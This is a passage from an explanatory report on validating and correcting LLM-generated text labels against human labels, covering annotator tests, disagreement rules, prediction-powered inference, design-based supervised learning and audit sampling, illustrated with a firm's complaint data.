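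A firm that tries dozens of combinations of model and prompt on the same sample will probably find some that pass the test by luck. It should use one sample to choose the combination and another to test it.

### What a pass can hide

A model can pass the test while failing completely on a rare category. Suppose 10 of 100 complaints are about refunds and four experts label all 100 correctly. A model that never answers "refund" ties with each expert on 90 complaints and loses on 10. With the allowance of 0.2 for experts, t is −3.3, so the model beats all four. Calderon and colleagues provide a modified test for unbalanced labels. A firm should use that version or check sensitivity on refund complaints separately.

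A model may also beat the human labellers without being any good, if they are careless or unsuited to the task. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask users to report how well the labellers agreed with one another. When agreement is low, they ask users to label more items and set the allowance below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend their version only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

High agreement doesn't solve the problem either, because the people may all make the same mistake. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categories, a model gets a perfect score by always giving the label most people chose. Suppose one trainer taught all four staff to file gift-card refunds under "payments", although they belong under "refunds" in the codebook, and 20 of the 100 complaints are about gift-card refunds. A model that follows the codebook loses to every member of staff on those 20 complaints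 and fails, even with an allowance of 0.2, while a model that repeats their mistake passes. Recruiting more staff who had the same trainer would make the wrong result look more certain.

Calderon and colleagues also describe a version that compares both the model and ordinary annotators with a single expert. It would expose the gift-card mistake if the expert knew the codebook, but not if the expert had learned from the same trainer.

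What a pass means also depends on which people the model is compared with. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) compared models with labels from two experienced coders who had a clear codebook and plenty of time. The best models agreed with those labels 87% to 93% of the time, which the study suggests may be more consistent than routine coding in many aid organisations. If a firm's alternative is a tired team working to a deadline, comparing the model only with experts in ideal conditions will understate its practical value. The firm still needs some expert labels to tell whether the team and the model are both poor.

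Sometimes neither the model's labels nor the person's are good enough. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) found agreement on evaluative language too low to use either set of labels for training a classifier. The study traced part of the problem to its guidelines, which did not make clear whether to label implied evaluations as well as explicit ones. A firm in that situation should rewrite its guidelines before choosing a labeller.

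### Rules for a single disputed label

When a person and a model label a complaint differently, the simplest rule is that the person's label always stands. The Ombuds Group's sign-off arrangement, in which a named handler reviews every output, works this way in effect. The rule makes responsibility clear, and the law sometimes requires a person to decide. The drawback is that the firm discards the model's correct alarms whenever the person rejects them.

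Another rule is to trust whichever is more accurate, the model or the person. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has used something close to this since well before LLMs were in common use. Its annual survey of workplace injuries collects short written accounts from employers, and each account needs codes for details such as the worker's occupation, the part of the body affected and the event. The Bureau's *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data* says that people coded every case until the 2014 survey. Since then, a model trained on earlier accounts and their codes has assigned a code whenever its confidence exceeds a set threshold, and people have assigned the rest. The model assigned 26% of occupation codes for 2014 and about 85% of all codes for 2019.

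The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Note to Reviewer* cites research in which a computer assigned codes at least as accurately as trained coders did. Nextgov's *How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data* (2019) reports that automation gave staff more time to review coded results and contact companies.

The Bureau has also moved work from the model back to people. For the 2020 survey, people coded every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona", because these were new and common. The Bureau later added them to the training data, and the automated share reached about 92% for 2021–22. It fell to 81% for 2023, when a new classification system came in and some of the old training data did not fit the new codes. A firm that launches a new product or rewrites its codebook can expect the same problem.

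The Bureau's threshold determines whether a person or the model codes a case, so it does not fully settle what to do when both have coded the same case and disagree. The model also learned from human codes, so it may repeat any mistakes the coders shared.

A third person can decide between them instead. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how models behave when users push them, three people and six LLMs labelled conversations. The codebook's author then used one written set of rules to review all three people's labels against the points where the models had disagreed with each other. Written rules help keep such decisions consistent, but the author was also one of the three people, so they were partly judging their own work.

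An adjudicator who doesn't know whether a label came from a person or a model has less reason to favour either. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), experts blindly checked human and LLM labels from a codebook with 72 codes. The human coders had applied some categories too sparingly. If the researchers had treated those human labels as correct, they would have counted some of the models' valid labels as errors. But adjudication takes extra expert time, and a firm that adjudicates only conflicts misses the mistakes that the person and the model share.

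Finally, the firm can record the complaint as ambiguous. Nakamura and colleagues recommend doing so whenever a reviewer cannot rule out another defensible label. They reason that when a total is reported as a range, marking a clear complaint as ambiguous makes the range wider than necessary, but marking an ambiguous one as clear can make it misleadingly narrow. This works for analysis, but a customer who has asked for a refund needs an answer, so in customer service the firm also needs a default for ambiguous cases, such as deciding them in the customer's favour.

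### Calculating which answer to follow

If a firm knows how often the model and the person each make mistakes, it can calculate how likely each is to be right when they disagree. Suppose that 10% of complaints report a safety problem, such as a kettle that overheats. Measured against adjudicated labels, the model has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and a trained reader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98. They label the same 10,000 complaints separately, and their errors are assumed for now to be unrelated.

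| Model | Person | Safety problems | Other complaints | Chance of a safety problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 720 | 9 | 98.8% |
| Yes | No | 180 | 441 | 29.0% |
| No | Yes | 80 | 171 | 31.9% |
| No | No | 20 | 8,379 | 0.2% |

When the model says yes and the person says no, the chance of a real problem is about 29%. The model correctly flags 900 of the 1,000 safety problems, and the person misses a fifth of those, or 180. The model also wrongly flags 450 other complaints, of which the person correctly clears 98%, or 441. The same result follows from multiplying the initial odds by the weight of each answer:

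(0.10 / 0.90) × (0.90 / 0.05) × (0.20 / 0.98) = 0.41,

and odds of 0.41 to 1 are a probability of 29%.

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the firm should follow whichever answer is more likely to be right. Safety problems are rare enough here that when only the person or only the model flags one, the alarm is more likely to be false than true, so the firm should side with whichever didn't flag it. The person is more accurate overall, at 96.2% compared with 94.5% for the model. But when only the person flags a problem, the chance that it is real is 32%, and always following the person would give the wrong answer on 171 of those 251 complaints.

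The answer changes if a miss costs five times as much as a false alarm. Ignoring the model's alert then has an expected cost of 0.29 × 5, or 1.45, while acting on it has an expected cost of 0.71. At that ratio, the firm should act whenever the chance of a real problem exceeds 1 / (1 + 5), or about 17%. For this conflict, the two choices have the same expected cost when a miss costs about 2.5 times as much as a false alarm.

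The next table applies four rules to all 10,000 complaints.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Total cost, equal costs | Total cost, a miss costs five times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the person | 200 | 180 | 380 | 1,180 |
| Follow the model | 100 | 450 | 550 | 950 |
| Act only if both say yes | 280 | 9 | 289 | 1,409 |
| Act if either says yes | 20 | 621 | 641 | 721 |

The rule that works best when misses and false alarms cost the same works worst when misses cost five times as much. The best rule also depends on how common safety problems are. If a faulty batch of kettles raised their share from 10% to 30%, the chance that the model was right when it raised an alert and the person disagreed would rise from 29% to 61%. The firm should then act on the alert even if both errors cost the same.

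### When the errors are related

The calculation assumes that the person is no more likely to miss a real safety problem when the model misses it too, and no more likely to raise a false alarm when the model raises one. These assumptions fail if some complaints, such as vaguely worded ones, mislead both the model and the person. They also fail if the person sees the model's label first. The Bureau of Labor Statistics proposed to study such an arrangement, in which human coders would see the computer's suggestions.

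In this example, correlated errors make agreement between the model and the person weaker evidence than the first table suggests, and they affect disagreements less. If the correlation between the model's errors and the person's is 0.3, for both misses and false alarms, the number of problems that both miss rises from 20 to 56, and the number of complaints that both wrongly flag rises from 9 to about 91. The chance of a real problem when only the model says yes hardly changes, at just under 29%.

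The 29% can change more if the person's and the model's errors are related in only one way. If the person missed every problem that the model missed, but their false alarms were still unrelated, the 29% would fall to 18%. That is just above the 17% needed to act when a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, so different error rates could reverse the decision.

A firm can avoid the assumption by measuring directly. It could draw a random sample of 100 complaints that only the model flagged and have an adjudicator check them. If 29 were real safety problems, the 95% margin of error would be about plus or minus nine percentage points. If the adjudicator's labels were reliable, the firm would have good evidence for acting on such alerts when missing a real problem costs five times as much as acting on a false alarm, and for ignoring them when the two cost the same.

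### The dispute over human labels as the gold standard

If the firm had measured error rates against the person's own labels, the person would have had perfect sensitivity and specificity by definition, and every disagreement would have counted as the model's mistake. The choice of reference label can therefore determine, before anyone collects data, which of them the firm trusts.

Nakamura and colleagues question the presumption that human labels take precedence, and cite other work that does the same, including a 2026 working paper by James Bisbee and Arthur Spirling, *What to do when humans are no longer the gold standard*. *AI and Research Methods*, a survey of LLM use in political science, also concludes that human-coded standards become less secure as models match or exceed people on some tasks. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) notes that two people often disagree about whether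 an advertisement tells a story, so checking a model against human labels means comparing two imperfect measurements. A researcher who adjusts the model's results to match the human labels may therefore move them towards the people's errors.

An organisation that gives up the presumption still needs a reference. In *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art*, slides from a year before that working paper, Bisbee and Spirling (2025) argue that errors by cheaper models will rarely overturn a study's conclusions, but they still require a gold-standard sample to check, produced by either people or a leading LLM. Using an LLM is cheaper, but models tend to share errors, so a leading model's labels may hide some of the cheaper model's mistakes. One of their examples shows why the check matters. Three versions of GPT missed between 34% and 42% of offensive social media posts but wrongly flagged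 only about 15% of the others.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, argue that researchers cannot assess a model's errors without a validation sample, which is one reason to collect human labels. Omar and colleagues give a different reason. They argue that for tasks such as rating the quality of a reply, no truth exists apart from human judgement, so any replacement for human raters has to preserve the labels people agree on.

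In *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, Hansen (2026) tries to validate labels without a human benchmark by testing whether an LLM can use them to reconstruct a passage that keeps the original's meaning. This could reveal labels that lose or distort information, and it costs less than human coding. But a wrong label could still pass if the labelling and reconstructing models misunderstand a term in the same way.

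The two sides are closer than they seem, since even Nakamura and colleagues' procedure has people label a small random sample. *Agreement Is Not Quality* concludes from its results that anyone who calls either the model or the person better should hold both to the same standard of evidence.

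## How can a small human-checked sample correct a large set of model labels?

Suppose a firm receives equal numbers of complaints from the north and the south, and 20% in each region are about billing. The model never labels other complaints as billing, but it misses 5% of the billing complaints from the north and 25% of those from the south, perhaps because southern customers use a different word for a bill. It labels 97% of all complaints correctly, yet its labels put the billing share at 19% in the north and 15% in the south, when the true shares are equal. The same error rates can also hide a real difference. If the true shares were 16% in the north and 20% in the south, the model's labels would give 15.2% and 15%.

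A firm can correct figures based on a model's labels by having people check a small random sample of complaints, then using the errors they find to adjust the results for all complaints. This removes the bias, but the margin of error is wider than one calculated from the model's labels alone.

### Why high accuracy is not enough

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patient records to test whether a new antibiotic causes more side effects than a standard drug. The true effect was a logistic regression coefficient of 1.00. They then simulated three labellers reading the records.

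| Labeller's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gets a random 15% of labels wrong | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects with the new drug, 1% with the standard one | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects with the new drug, 30% with the standard one | 93.8% | 1.43 |

Random errors make the two groups look more alike, which pulls the estimate towards zero. Errors that depend on the drug can push it either way, and in this simulation they did so in labellers with much higher accuracy. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) states more generally that even 95% accuracy does not limit the bias if the errors are related to what the researcher is studying.

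Yang and Wang found the same problem in real data. In a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 young pupils, the estimated effect on social studies writing was 0.44 when trained people scored the essays. When eight LLMs scored them instead, every model's scores showed a benefit, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not give the estimate closest to the human one. In a second study, on whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news, labels from two of the eight models reversed the original finding. The human labels may also contain errors, but the models' estimates differ too much for all of them to be right.

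Analysts who check that a model agrees well with people on a sample, then use its labels unadjusted, therefore have little protection against bias. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, criticise a similar habit among researchers who use LLMs to simulate participants in experiments. They argue that resemblance to human answers cannot rule out systematic bias, and that researchers who want to confirm a finding should use statistical methods to combine the model's answers with human data.

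### How often the errors change a conclusion

The largest test of this problem is *Large Language Model Hacking*, by Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025). They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies and had 18 models label the texts with several prompts each, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they compared the conclusion from the model's labels with the one from human labels. They counted the model's conclusion as wrong if its labels showed a statistically significant difference that the human labels did not, failed to show one that the human labels did, or reversed its direction.

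Labels from the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and those from the smallest models about half the time. Random labels would have led to wrong conclusions 53% of the time, so the smallest models were barely better than chance. These rates give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. When the human labels showed no difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one in 26% of cases. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%.

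Accurate labels did not guarantee correct conclusions. On one task, a model and prompt with an F1 score of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Neither high agreement among the human labellers nor passing the alternative annotator test predicted fewer wrong conclusions. The error rate was highest, approaching 70%, when the result was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

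Using only 100 human labels and no model, Baumann and colleagues found a difference that did not exist about 10% of the time. That false positive rate is twice the 5% the test is supposed to allow, but well below the 30% to 40% they found when they combined human labels with the model's labels without any correction.

The 31% figure is for models from 2024 and early 2025, including Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o. There seems to be no full replication with current models. The closest newer test is in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026), which tried 20 models up to Claude Opus 4.8 on two tasks with known answers. In one task, the models decided whether AI had written each of 100 scientific peer reviews. The reviews were from 2020, before the public had chatbots, so the right answer was always no. The five newest models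 wrongly flagged at most 2% of the reviews under any of 11 set-ups. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, flagged none when it read the reviews one at a time and 11% to 13% when it read them in batches of ten.

In the other task, the models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. They should have picked the second day about half the time. Thomas and colleagues counted 53% or more as a false effect, which is a low threshold for 100 diaries. Only two of more than 180 results reached 59%, their threshold for statistical significance. Newer models may well make fewer damaging errors, but two tasks with 100 items each are too little evidence to replace the 31% with a new figure.

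Thomas and colleagues focus mainly on a different danger, that an analyst can keep changing the prompt until the result looks right. For 94% of the hypotheses where no difference existed, Baumann and colleagues found at least one combination of model and prompt that produced a false one. Even with only the seven best models, the figure was 70%. Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers publish their prompt and analysis in advance, then run them on the next suitable model to be released. This would have stopped about 73% of the false effects in their tests, but would have required an average wait of two weeks.

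### Correcting a total

The simplest correction starts from an identity that holds for any set of complaints:

average human label = average model label + average of (human label − model label).

Here a label is 1 for billing and 0 for anything else, so an average is a share. The firm can compute the average model label for every complaint at little cost. It cannot compute the average difference for every complaint, because that would take a human label for each one, but it can estimate it from an audit sample:

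corrected share = model's share over all complaints + average (human − model) in the audit sample.

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 as prediction-powered inference (PPI). The estimate is right on average even if the model is biased, because the audit sample measures the bias and the formula subtracts it.

Suppose the model labels 30% of 10,000 complaints as billing. The firm draws a separate random sample of 400 complaints from the same period, and both the model and staff label each one.

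| | People: billing | People: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model: billing** | 92 | 36 | 128 |
| **Model: other** | 8 | 264 | 272 |
| **Total** | 100 | 300 | 400 |

In the sample of 400 complaints, the model labels 32% as billing and people label 25%. The model's false positives make up 9% of the sample and its false negatives 2%, so it overcounts by 7 percentage points. The corrected share is 30 − 7, or 23%.

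To find the margin of error, the firm needs to know how much the differences vary. The human label minus the model label is −1 for 9% of the sample, +1 for 2% and 0 for the other 89%. The variance is 0.09 + 0.02 − 0.07², or 0.105. The model's labels on the 10,000 complaints have a variance of 0.30 × 0.70, or 0.21. The 95% margin is therefore

1.96 × √(0.105 / 400 + 0.21 / 10,000) = 0.033,

so the answer is 23%, give or take 3.3 points. Using only the 400 human labels, the firm would report 25%, give or take 4.2 points. The correction is more precise because the model and people agree on most complaints, so the differences vary less than the human labels do. To reach 3.3 points with people alone, staff would have to label about 660 complaints.

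Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 audited complaints. Having the model label a million complaints instead of 10,000 would narrow the margin only from 3.3 to 3.2 points, while auditing 1,600 instead of 400 would narrow it to 1.8. Without the correction, the firm would report 30%, give or take 0.9 points, which looks far more precise but is centred on the wrong number.

The firm should tell its managers both figures, since the gap between 30% and 23% shows how much the correction changes the result. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) similarly recommends that researchers report the prompt, the validation sample, the share of the category of interest and whether the model's labels materially change that share.

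### How much to rely on the model

The formula above applies the model's labels at full strength. A refined version, called PPI++, multiplies them by a weight, λ:

corrected share = λ × model's share over all complaints + average (human − λ × model) in the audit sample.

A weight of 0 leaves out the model's labels, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed weight, and that with the right weight it is at least as precise as an estimate from human labels alone.

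The best weight depends on how strongly the human and model labels are correlated. In the example, people and the model both chose billing for 23% of the sample. If their labels had been unrelated, both would have chosen it for 0.25 × 0.32, or 8%. The covariance is the difference between these shares, 0.15. Dividing it by the variance of the model's labels, 0.218, and adjusting slightly for the two sample sizes gives a weight of about 0.66. The corrected share is then 23.7%, plus or minus 2.9 percentage points.

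*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning an audit. The number of human labels a firm needs falls by a fraction of roughly R², the square of the correlation between human and model labels. In the example, the correlation is 0.74, so R² is 0.55, and the firm would need about 180 human labels to match the 4.2-point margin that 400 give on their own.

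These savings depend on having a model that is good enough. At full strength, the correction can be less precise than human labels alone. With billing at 25% of complaints and equal numbers of false positives and false negatives, this happens once people and the model disagree on more than about 18% of complaints. Choosing a better weight reduces the problem, but the firm has to estimate that weight from a limited sample, which adds some error of its own. *No Free Lunch* (2025) works out the minimum correlation for one version of PPI++ to help, using normally distributed data as a rough guide:

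minimum correlation = 1 / √(n / 2 − 2),

where n is the number of human labels. With 20 labels, the correlation must exceed 0.35. With 400, it only has to exceed 0.07, which most usable models should manage.

### Using probabilities in place of hard labels

A firm can often get a more precise corrected estimate from the same model by asking it how likely each category is. Suppose the model gives one complaint a 55% chance of being about billing and another a 98% chance. A hard label, which records only whether a complaint is about billing, would be 1 for both. If a person decides that the first complaint is not about billing, the hard label is off by 1, while the probability is off by only 0.55. Smaller differences between the model's output and the person's decision give the corrected estimate a narrower margin of error.

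*Beyond Hard Labels* tests this with GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B on news sentences, online comments and reports of protests. Each model assigned a probability to every category, and the researchers derived the hard label from the same answer, so nothing else differed in the comparison. The goal was to estimate differences between groups, such as news outlets or years, with a few hundred human labels.

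Without any human correction, probabilities did better than hard labels in only five of nine comparisons. With a correction like PPI, they did better in all nine and reduced the typical error by 3% to 21%. Even inaccurate probabilities could help if they contained some information that the hard labels lost, because the human labels corrected any overall tendency to be too high or too low. On the news sentences, for example, when a model gave a category a higher probability, a larger share of the five human readers usually chose it too, although this did not hold for sentences that mixed fact and opinion.

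A simple correction can give larger errors than human labels alone. Applied at full strength to hard labels, it did so for all three models on both the comments and the protest reports. Using probabilities instead of hard labels avoided this in four of the six cases. A more flexible correction, design-based supervised learning, gave smaller errors than human labels alone in every case, with either hard labels or probabilities. Using it with probabilities reduced the number of human labels needed by a further 6% to 12% on the news sentences at the smaller sample sizes tested, but by almost nothing with Luna on the comments.

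### Comparing groups and sampling unevenly

Design-based supervised learning (DSL), which Naoki Egami and colleagues introduced in 2023, suits a firm that wants to compare regions, products and months as well as correct a single total. It gives every complaint a corrected value, which the firm can then use in a regression or any similar analysis:

corrected value = g + (R / π) × (y − g).

Here g is the predicted chance that a person would label the complaint as billing, and y is the human label. R is 1 if a person checked the complaint and 0 if nobody did, and π is the probability that the firm selected it for checking.

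Suppose that the firm checks one complaint in 25, so π is 0.04, and that the model predicts a 0.8 chance that a complaint is about billing when a person would label it 0, not about billing. If nobody checks the complaint, its corrected value is 0.8. If somebody does, the value is 0.8 + 25 × (0 − 0.8), or −19.2. The error is multiplied by 25 because each checked complaint represents itself and 24 similar ones that nobody checked. Neither value makes sense as a label, but the average over repeated samples is 0.96 × 0.8 + 0.04 × (−19.2), which is exactly 0, the human label.

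The firm produces the prediction g by training a small statistical model on the human labels. This model can use the language model's label along with other facts, such as the region or the length of the complaint. To keep a complaint's own human label from influencing its prediction, the firm splits the data into parts, often five, and predicts each part using human labels from the others. Poor predictions make the results less precise but don't bias them.

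The method depends on the firm knowing π. Suppose that staff check one in ten of the 3,000 complaints the model labelled as billing and one in 50 of the other 7,000. Of the 300 flagged complaints they check, 84 are not about billing. Of the 140 others, 4 are. Each error in the first group represents 10 complaints and each error in the second represents 50, so the corrected total is

3,000 − 84 × 10 + 4 × 50 = 2,360,

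or 23.6%. An analyst who ignored the different sampling rates would find a net overcount of 80 in 440 complaints, or 18%, and would wrongly cut the share to about 12%.

Every complaint must have some chance of being selected for human review. If staff checked only the complaints the model had flagged, they would never see the 200 billing complaints it missed, however many they read. To save time, the firm may check some kinds of complaint more often than others, as long as every complaint still has some chance of selection and the firm records that chance. If staff picked complaints because they looked interesting, the firm usually cannot work out these probabilities later.

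Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared PPI and DSL on four data sets, using labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two other LLMs and BERT, an older language model. They measured how close each method came to the result of having experts label everything. On average, both methods came closer than the available expert labels alone, and DSL usually came closest. But on a data set about misinformation, DSL did worse than both PPI and expert labels alone at every sample size, and the researchers could not explain why. They tested only samples of at least 200 expert labels because the corrections became unstable below that.

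### When the human labels are noisy too

All of these methods pull the results towards the human labels, including shared mistakes such as filing gift-card refunds under "payments".

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, extend DSL to a common arrangement in which two people label each audited item and an expert adjudicates only some of them. The data has three tiers:

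- Every complaint has a label or score from the model.
- A random sample of complaints also has labels from two members of staff.
- A random part of that sample also has an adjudicated label.

The method makes two corrections, starting with the staff's labels. From the adjudicated complaints, the firm learns to predict the adjudicator's decision using the two staff labels, the model's score and any other facts. It then corrects those predictions:

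M = μ + (V / ρ) × (A − μ).

Here μ is the predicted chance that the adjudicator would choose billing, A is the adjudicator's label, V is 1 if the complaint went to adjudication and 0 otherwise, and ρ is the probability that it would be sent. The result, M, replaces the human label y in the DSL formula, which is the outer correction that adjusts the model's labels for all 10,000 complaints.

Suppose both members of staff label a complaint as billing, the predicted chance is 0.9, and the firm sends one in five such complaints to the adjudicator. If the firm doesn't send this one, M is 0.9. If the firm sends it and the adjudicator rejects the label, M is 0.9 + 5 × (0 − 0.9), or −3.6. As before, the two values, weighted by how often each occurs, average to the right answer, 0.

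The firm can send conflicts to adjudication more often than agreements, but it must send some agreements. Otherwise it would never discover the gift-card mistake, because the staff agree on it. The adjudicator must not make the same mistake, because the method passes on any bias in the adjudicated labels.

Chew and Williams tested the method on simulated data sets of 50,000 items, auditing a tenth of them. They estimated how strongly the label was related to another variable; the true value was 1. The model's scores alone, one person's labels alone, and ordinary DSL with the two people's majority vote all gave estimates that were 0.41 to 0.85 too low. In 1,000 runs of each simulation, their 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value. Majority voting did not help because both people tended to mislabel hard items.

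Ordinary DSL that used only the adjudicated labels was unbiased, but it did not use the staff's labels for the other audited items. The new method used those labels and was also unbiased.

| Simulated conditions | Share of audited items adjudicated | Reduction in error compared with adjudicated labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| Good model, reliable people | 25% | 17% |
| Average model and people | 25% | 10% |
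| Weak model, unreliable people | 10% | 1% |

The reduction was about 15% on about 116,000 Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had labelled for personal attacks. The answer treated as true was an estimate from a separate group of crowd workers, so this test shows that the method can recover that group's view, but not that the view is correct.

When the aim was to estimate a total, the reductions in the three simulations were similar, at 19%, 12% and 1%. With the weak model and unreliable people, one person's labels alone gave a smaller typical error than the new method, 2.4 points compared with 3.4. But the 95% confidence intervals from that person's labels contained the true share only 54% of the time, so managers would have been badly misled about how far to trust the estimate.

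### The price of correction

A correction widens the margin of error, so it can hide real differences. Suppose the firm has 5,000 complaints each from the north and the south, audits 200 from each, and finds the same error rates as in the billing example. If the true shares differ by four points, the uncorrected labels would show a significant difference more than 90% of the time. The corrected estimate would show one only about 22% of the time, and the human labels alone about 15%. But the uncorrected labels would also nearly always show a significant difference in this section's opening example, where the regions were identical.

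Baumann and colleagues measured this trade-off across their tasks, testing DSL and a related method that uses the model's stated confidence to help choose which items people check. The corrections sharply reduced false positives, in one case to the intended 5% with only 100 human labels. However, the share of real effects that went undetected was up to 60 percentage points higher than when human labels were added to the model's labels without correction.

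Baumann and colleagues found that 1,000 human labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions on average, about 20%, than any method that used an LLM. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, in which a well-chosen weight never makes the estimate less precise, or with the results of Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues. Part of the explanation may be that Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues measured how far each estimate was from the reference, while Baumann and colleagues counted how often a result fell on the wrong side of a significance threshold. DSL, the only correction both teams tested, was also the one whose performance varied most between data sets. A firm can check whether the model helps on its own data by computing the margin of error with and without it.

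Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on what the firm will do with the answer. If it plans to close a southern billing office because of a regional difference, acting on a false difference would be expensive, so it should use the corrected estimate or human labels alone. If it only wants a list of possible problems for staff to investigate, it can start from the uncorrected labels, because staff will weed out the false leads.

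The benchmark itself is also open to objection, because Baumann and colleagues treated human labels as the truth and so counted it as a model error whenever the model was right and the person wrong. They tried to limit this by removing items on which the human labellers disagreed, but in many tasks they could not detect disagreement because each item had only one human label. They acknowledge that the real error rate could be higher or lower than 31%.

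The objection weakens the comparison between models and people more than the comparison between corrected estimates and human labels alone, because the latter two are both meant to estimate the same human answer. It also does not affect the finding about prompts. If two reasonable prompts lead to opposite conclusions from the same texts, at least one conclusion is wrong, regardless of the human labels.

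Removing the disputed items also means that the results describe texts with fairly clear labels. For complaints that could reasonably go under either "refunds" or "delays", a correction will produce a single figure with a margin of error, but this covers only sampling error, not the choice between two defensible readings. A firm still needs to report a range to reflect that choice.

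## Where should limited human review be spent?

A firm that wants to correct its complaint totals needs people to check a random sample, but random checks are a slow way to find mistakes. If 5% of a chat assistant's replies are wrong, staff who read replies at random will find about one mistake in every 20. In the same hours, they would fix more mistakes by reading the replies most likely to be wrong, or prevent more harm by reading those where a mistake would do the most damage. However, the error rate among replies chosen in these ways is not a reliable estimate of the error rate across all replies.

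### Measuring errors and fixing them

Suppose an assistant sends 10,000 replies in a month and an automatic check flags 1,000 of them as doubtful. Staff read all 1,000 and find that 300 are wrong. Nobody has read the other 9,000, so the overall error rate could in principle be anywhere from 3% to 93%.

Staff can estimate how many mistakes are in the unflagged replies by checking a small random sample of them. If they read 300 of the 9,000 and find 6 wrong, each of those 6 represents 30 replies, so the unflagged replies contain about 180 mistakes. Adding the 300 mistakes found among the flagged replies gives an estimated overall error rate of 480 / 10,000, or 4.8%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points. Without that weighting, the estimate from the 1,300 checked replies would be 24%.

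Reading more replies may not remove this bias. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a model's scores determine which items people check, a plain average of the checked items can stay wrong however many are checked. The paper's remedy, as in design-based supervised learning, is to give every item a known minimum chance of being checked. Setting that minimum very low saves review time but makes the estimate unstable. If staff read only 30 of the 9,000 unflagged replies, finding one more mistake would raise the estimated number of mistakes by 300.

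If the firm had instead chosen all 1,300 checks at random, the margin of error would have been slightly narrower, at 1.2 points, but staff would have found only about 62 mistakes to fix rather than 306.

If measurement is the only aim, most of the checks should go to replies that nobody flagged. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* gives the size of a purely random audit as

number of checks = θ(1 − θ) / τ²,

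where θ is the share of correct outputs and τ is the standard error the firm will accept. For a margin of one point in this example, the firm needs about 1,760 checks. Sampling flagged and unflagged replies at different rates reduces the number to about 1,130, of which only 300 or so are flagged replies. The unflagged ones need more checks because there are nine times as many of them, even though each is much less likely to be wrong.

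### Routing by confidence and disagreement

To find mistakes, many systems accept the model's label when its confidence is above a threshold and send the item to a person otherwise. Tavakoli and Zamani (2025), in *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, tested a version of this on search clarifications, the multiple-choice questions that a search engine shows when a query is ambiguous. Crowd workers had already rated 1,034 of them in five ways, including overall quality and how well the options covered the query.

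Four models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, rated the same clarifications and stated their confidence as a percentage. The system accepted the majority label if the average of the four confidence figures was high enough and their standard deviation low enough. To set the two thresholds, Tavakoli and Zamani tried many combinations on a random 10% of the items, looking for the least human work that still gave a weighted kappa of at least 0.7 with the crowd's labels. (Weighted kappa is an agreement coefficient that penalises large differences more than small ones.) For preference ratings on a five-star scale, they chose a minimum average confidence of 90% and a maximum standard deviation of 14 points.

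The system reduced the number of preference ratings people had to make by 45%, and the number of ratings of the other four kinds by 24% to 30%. Its weighted kappa was between 0.76 and 0.85, while no single model scored above 0.38.

These agreement figures are inflated because each item sent for review received the crowd's label, which was also the reference label for scoring. Reviewed items therefore always matched, and every difference was in a label that the system had accepted without review. For the preference ratings, 239 of the 1,034 final labels differed from the crowd's. About 465 labels had skipped review, so roughly half of these were wrong by the study's own standard, although three-quarters of the wrong labels were off by only one star. The system did tend to accept easier items, since the best single model matched the crowd on 39% of all items. A firm that needed accurate individual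 labels still could not have released the unreviewed ones.

The standard deviation also measures cross-model disagreement only indirectly, because it compares the models' confidence and ignores their labels. If all four models were 95% confident but chose different labels, the item would pass. Comparing the labels would catch such cases.

Judging a threshold by the accuracy of the labels it lets through is more informative. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested a threshold of 0.9 this way. On the median task, 38% of items passed and 81.5% of their labels were correct, short of the study's 85% minimum. On a task about empathy, the threshold barely improved accuracy. 78% of items passed, but only 38.3% of their labels were correct, compared with 37.1% for the task as a whole.

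Before choosing a threshold, a firm should check on each task that the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence are correct. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) recommends the same check because its method for setting thresholds assumes calibrated probabilities. The method also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes.

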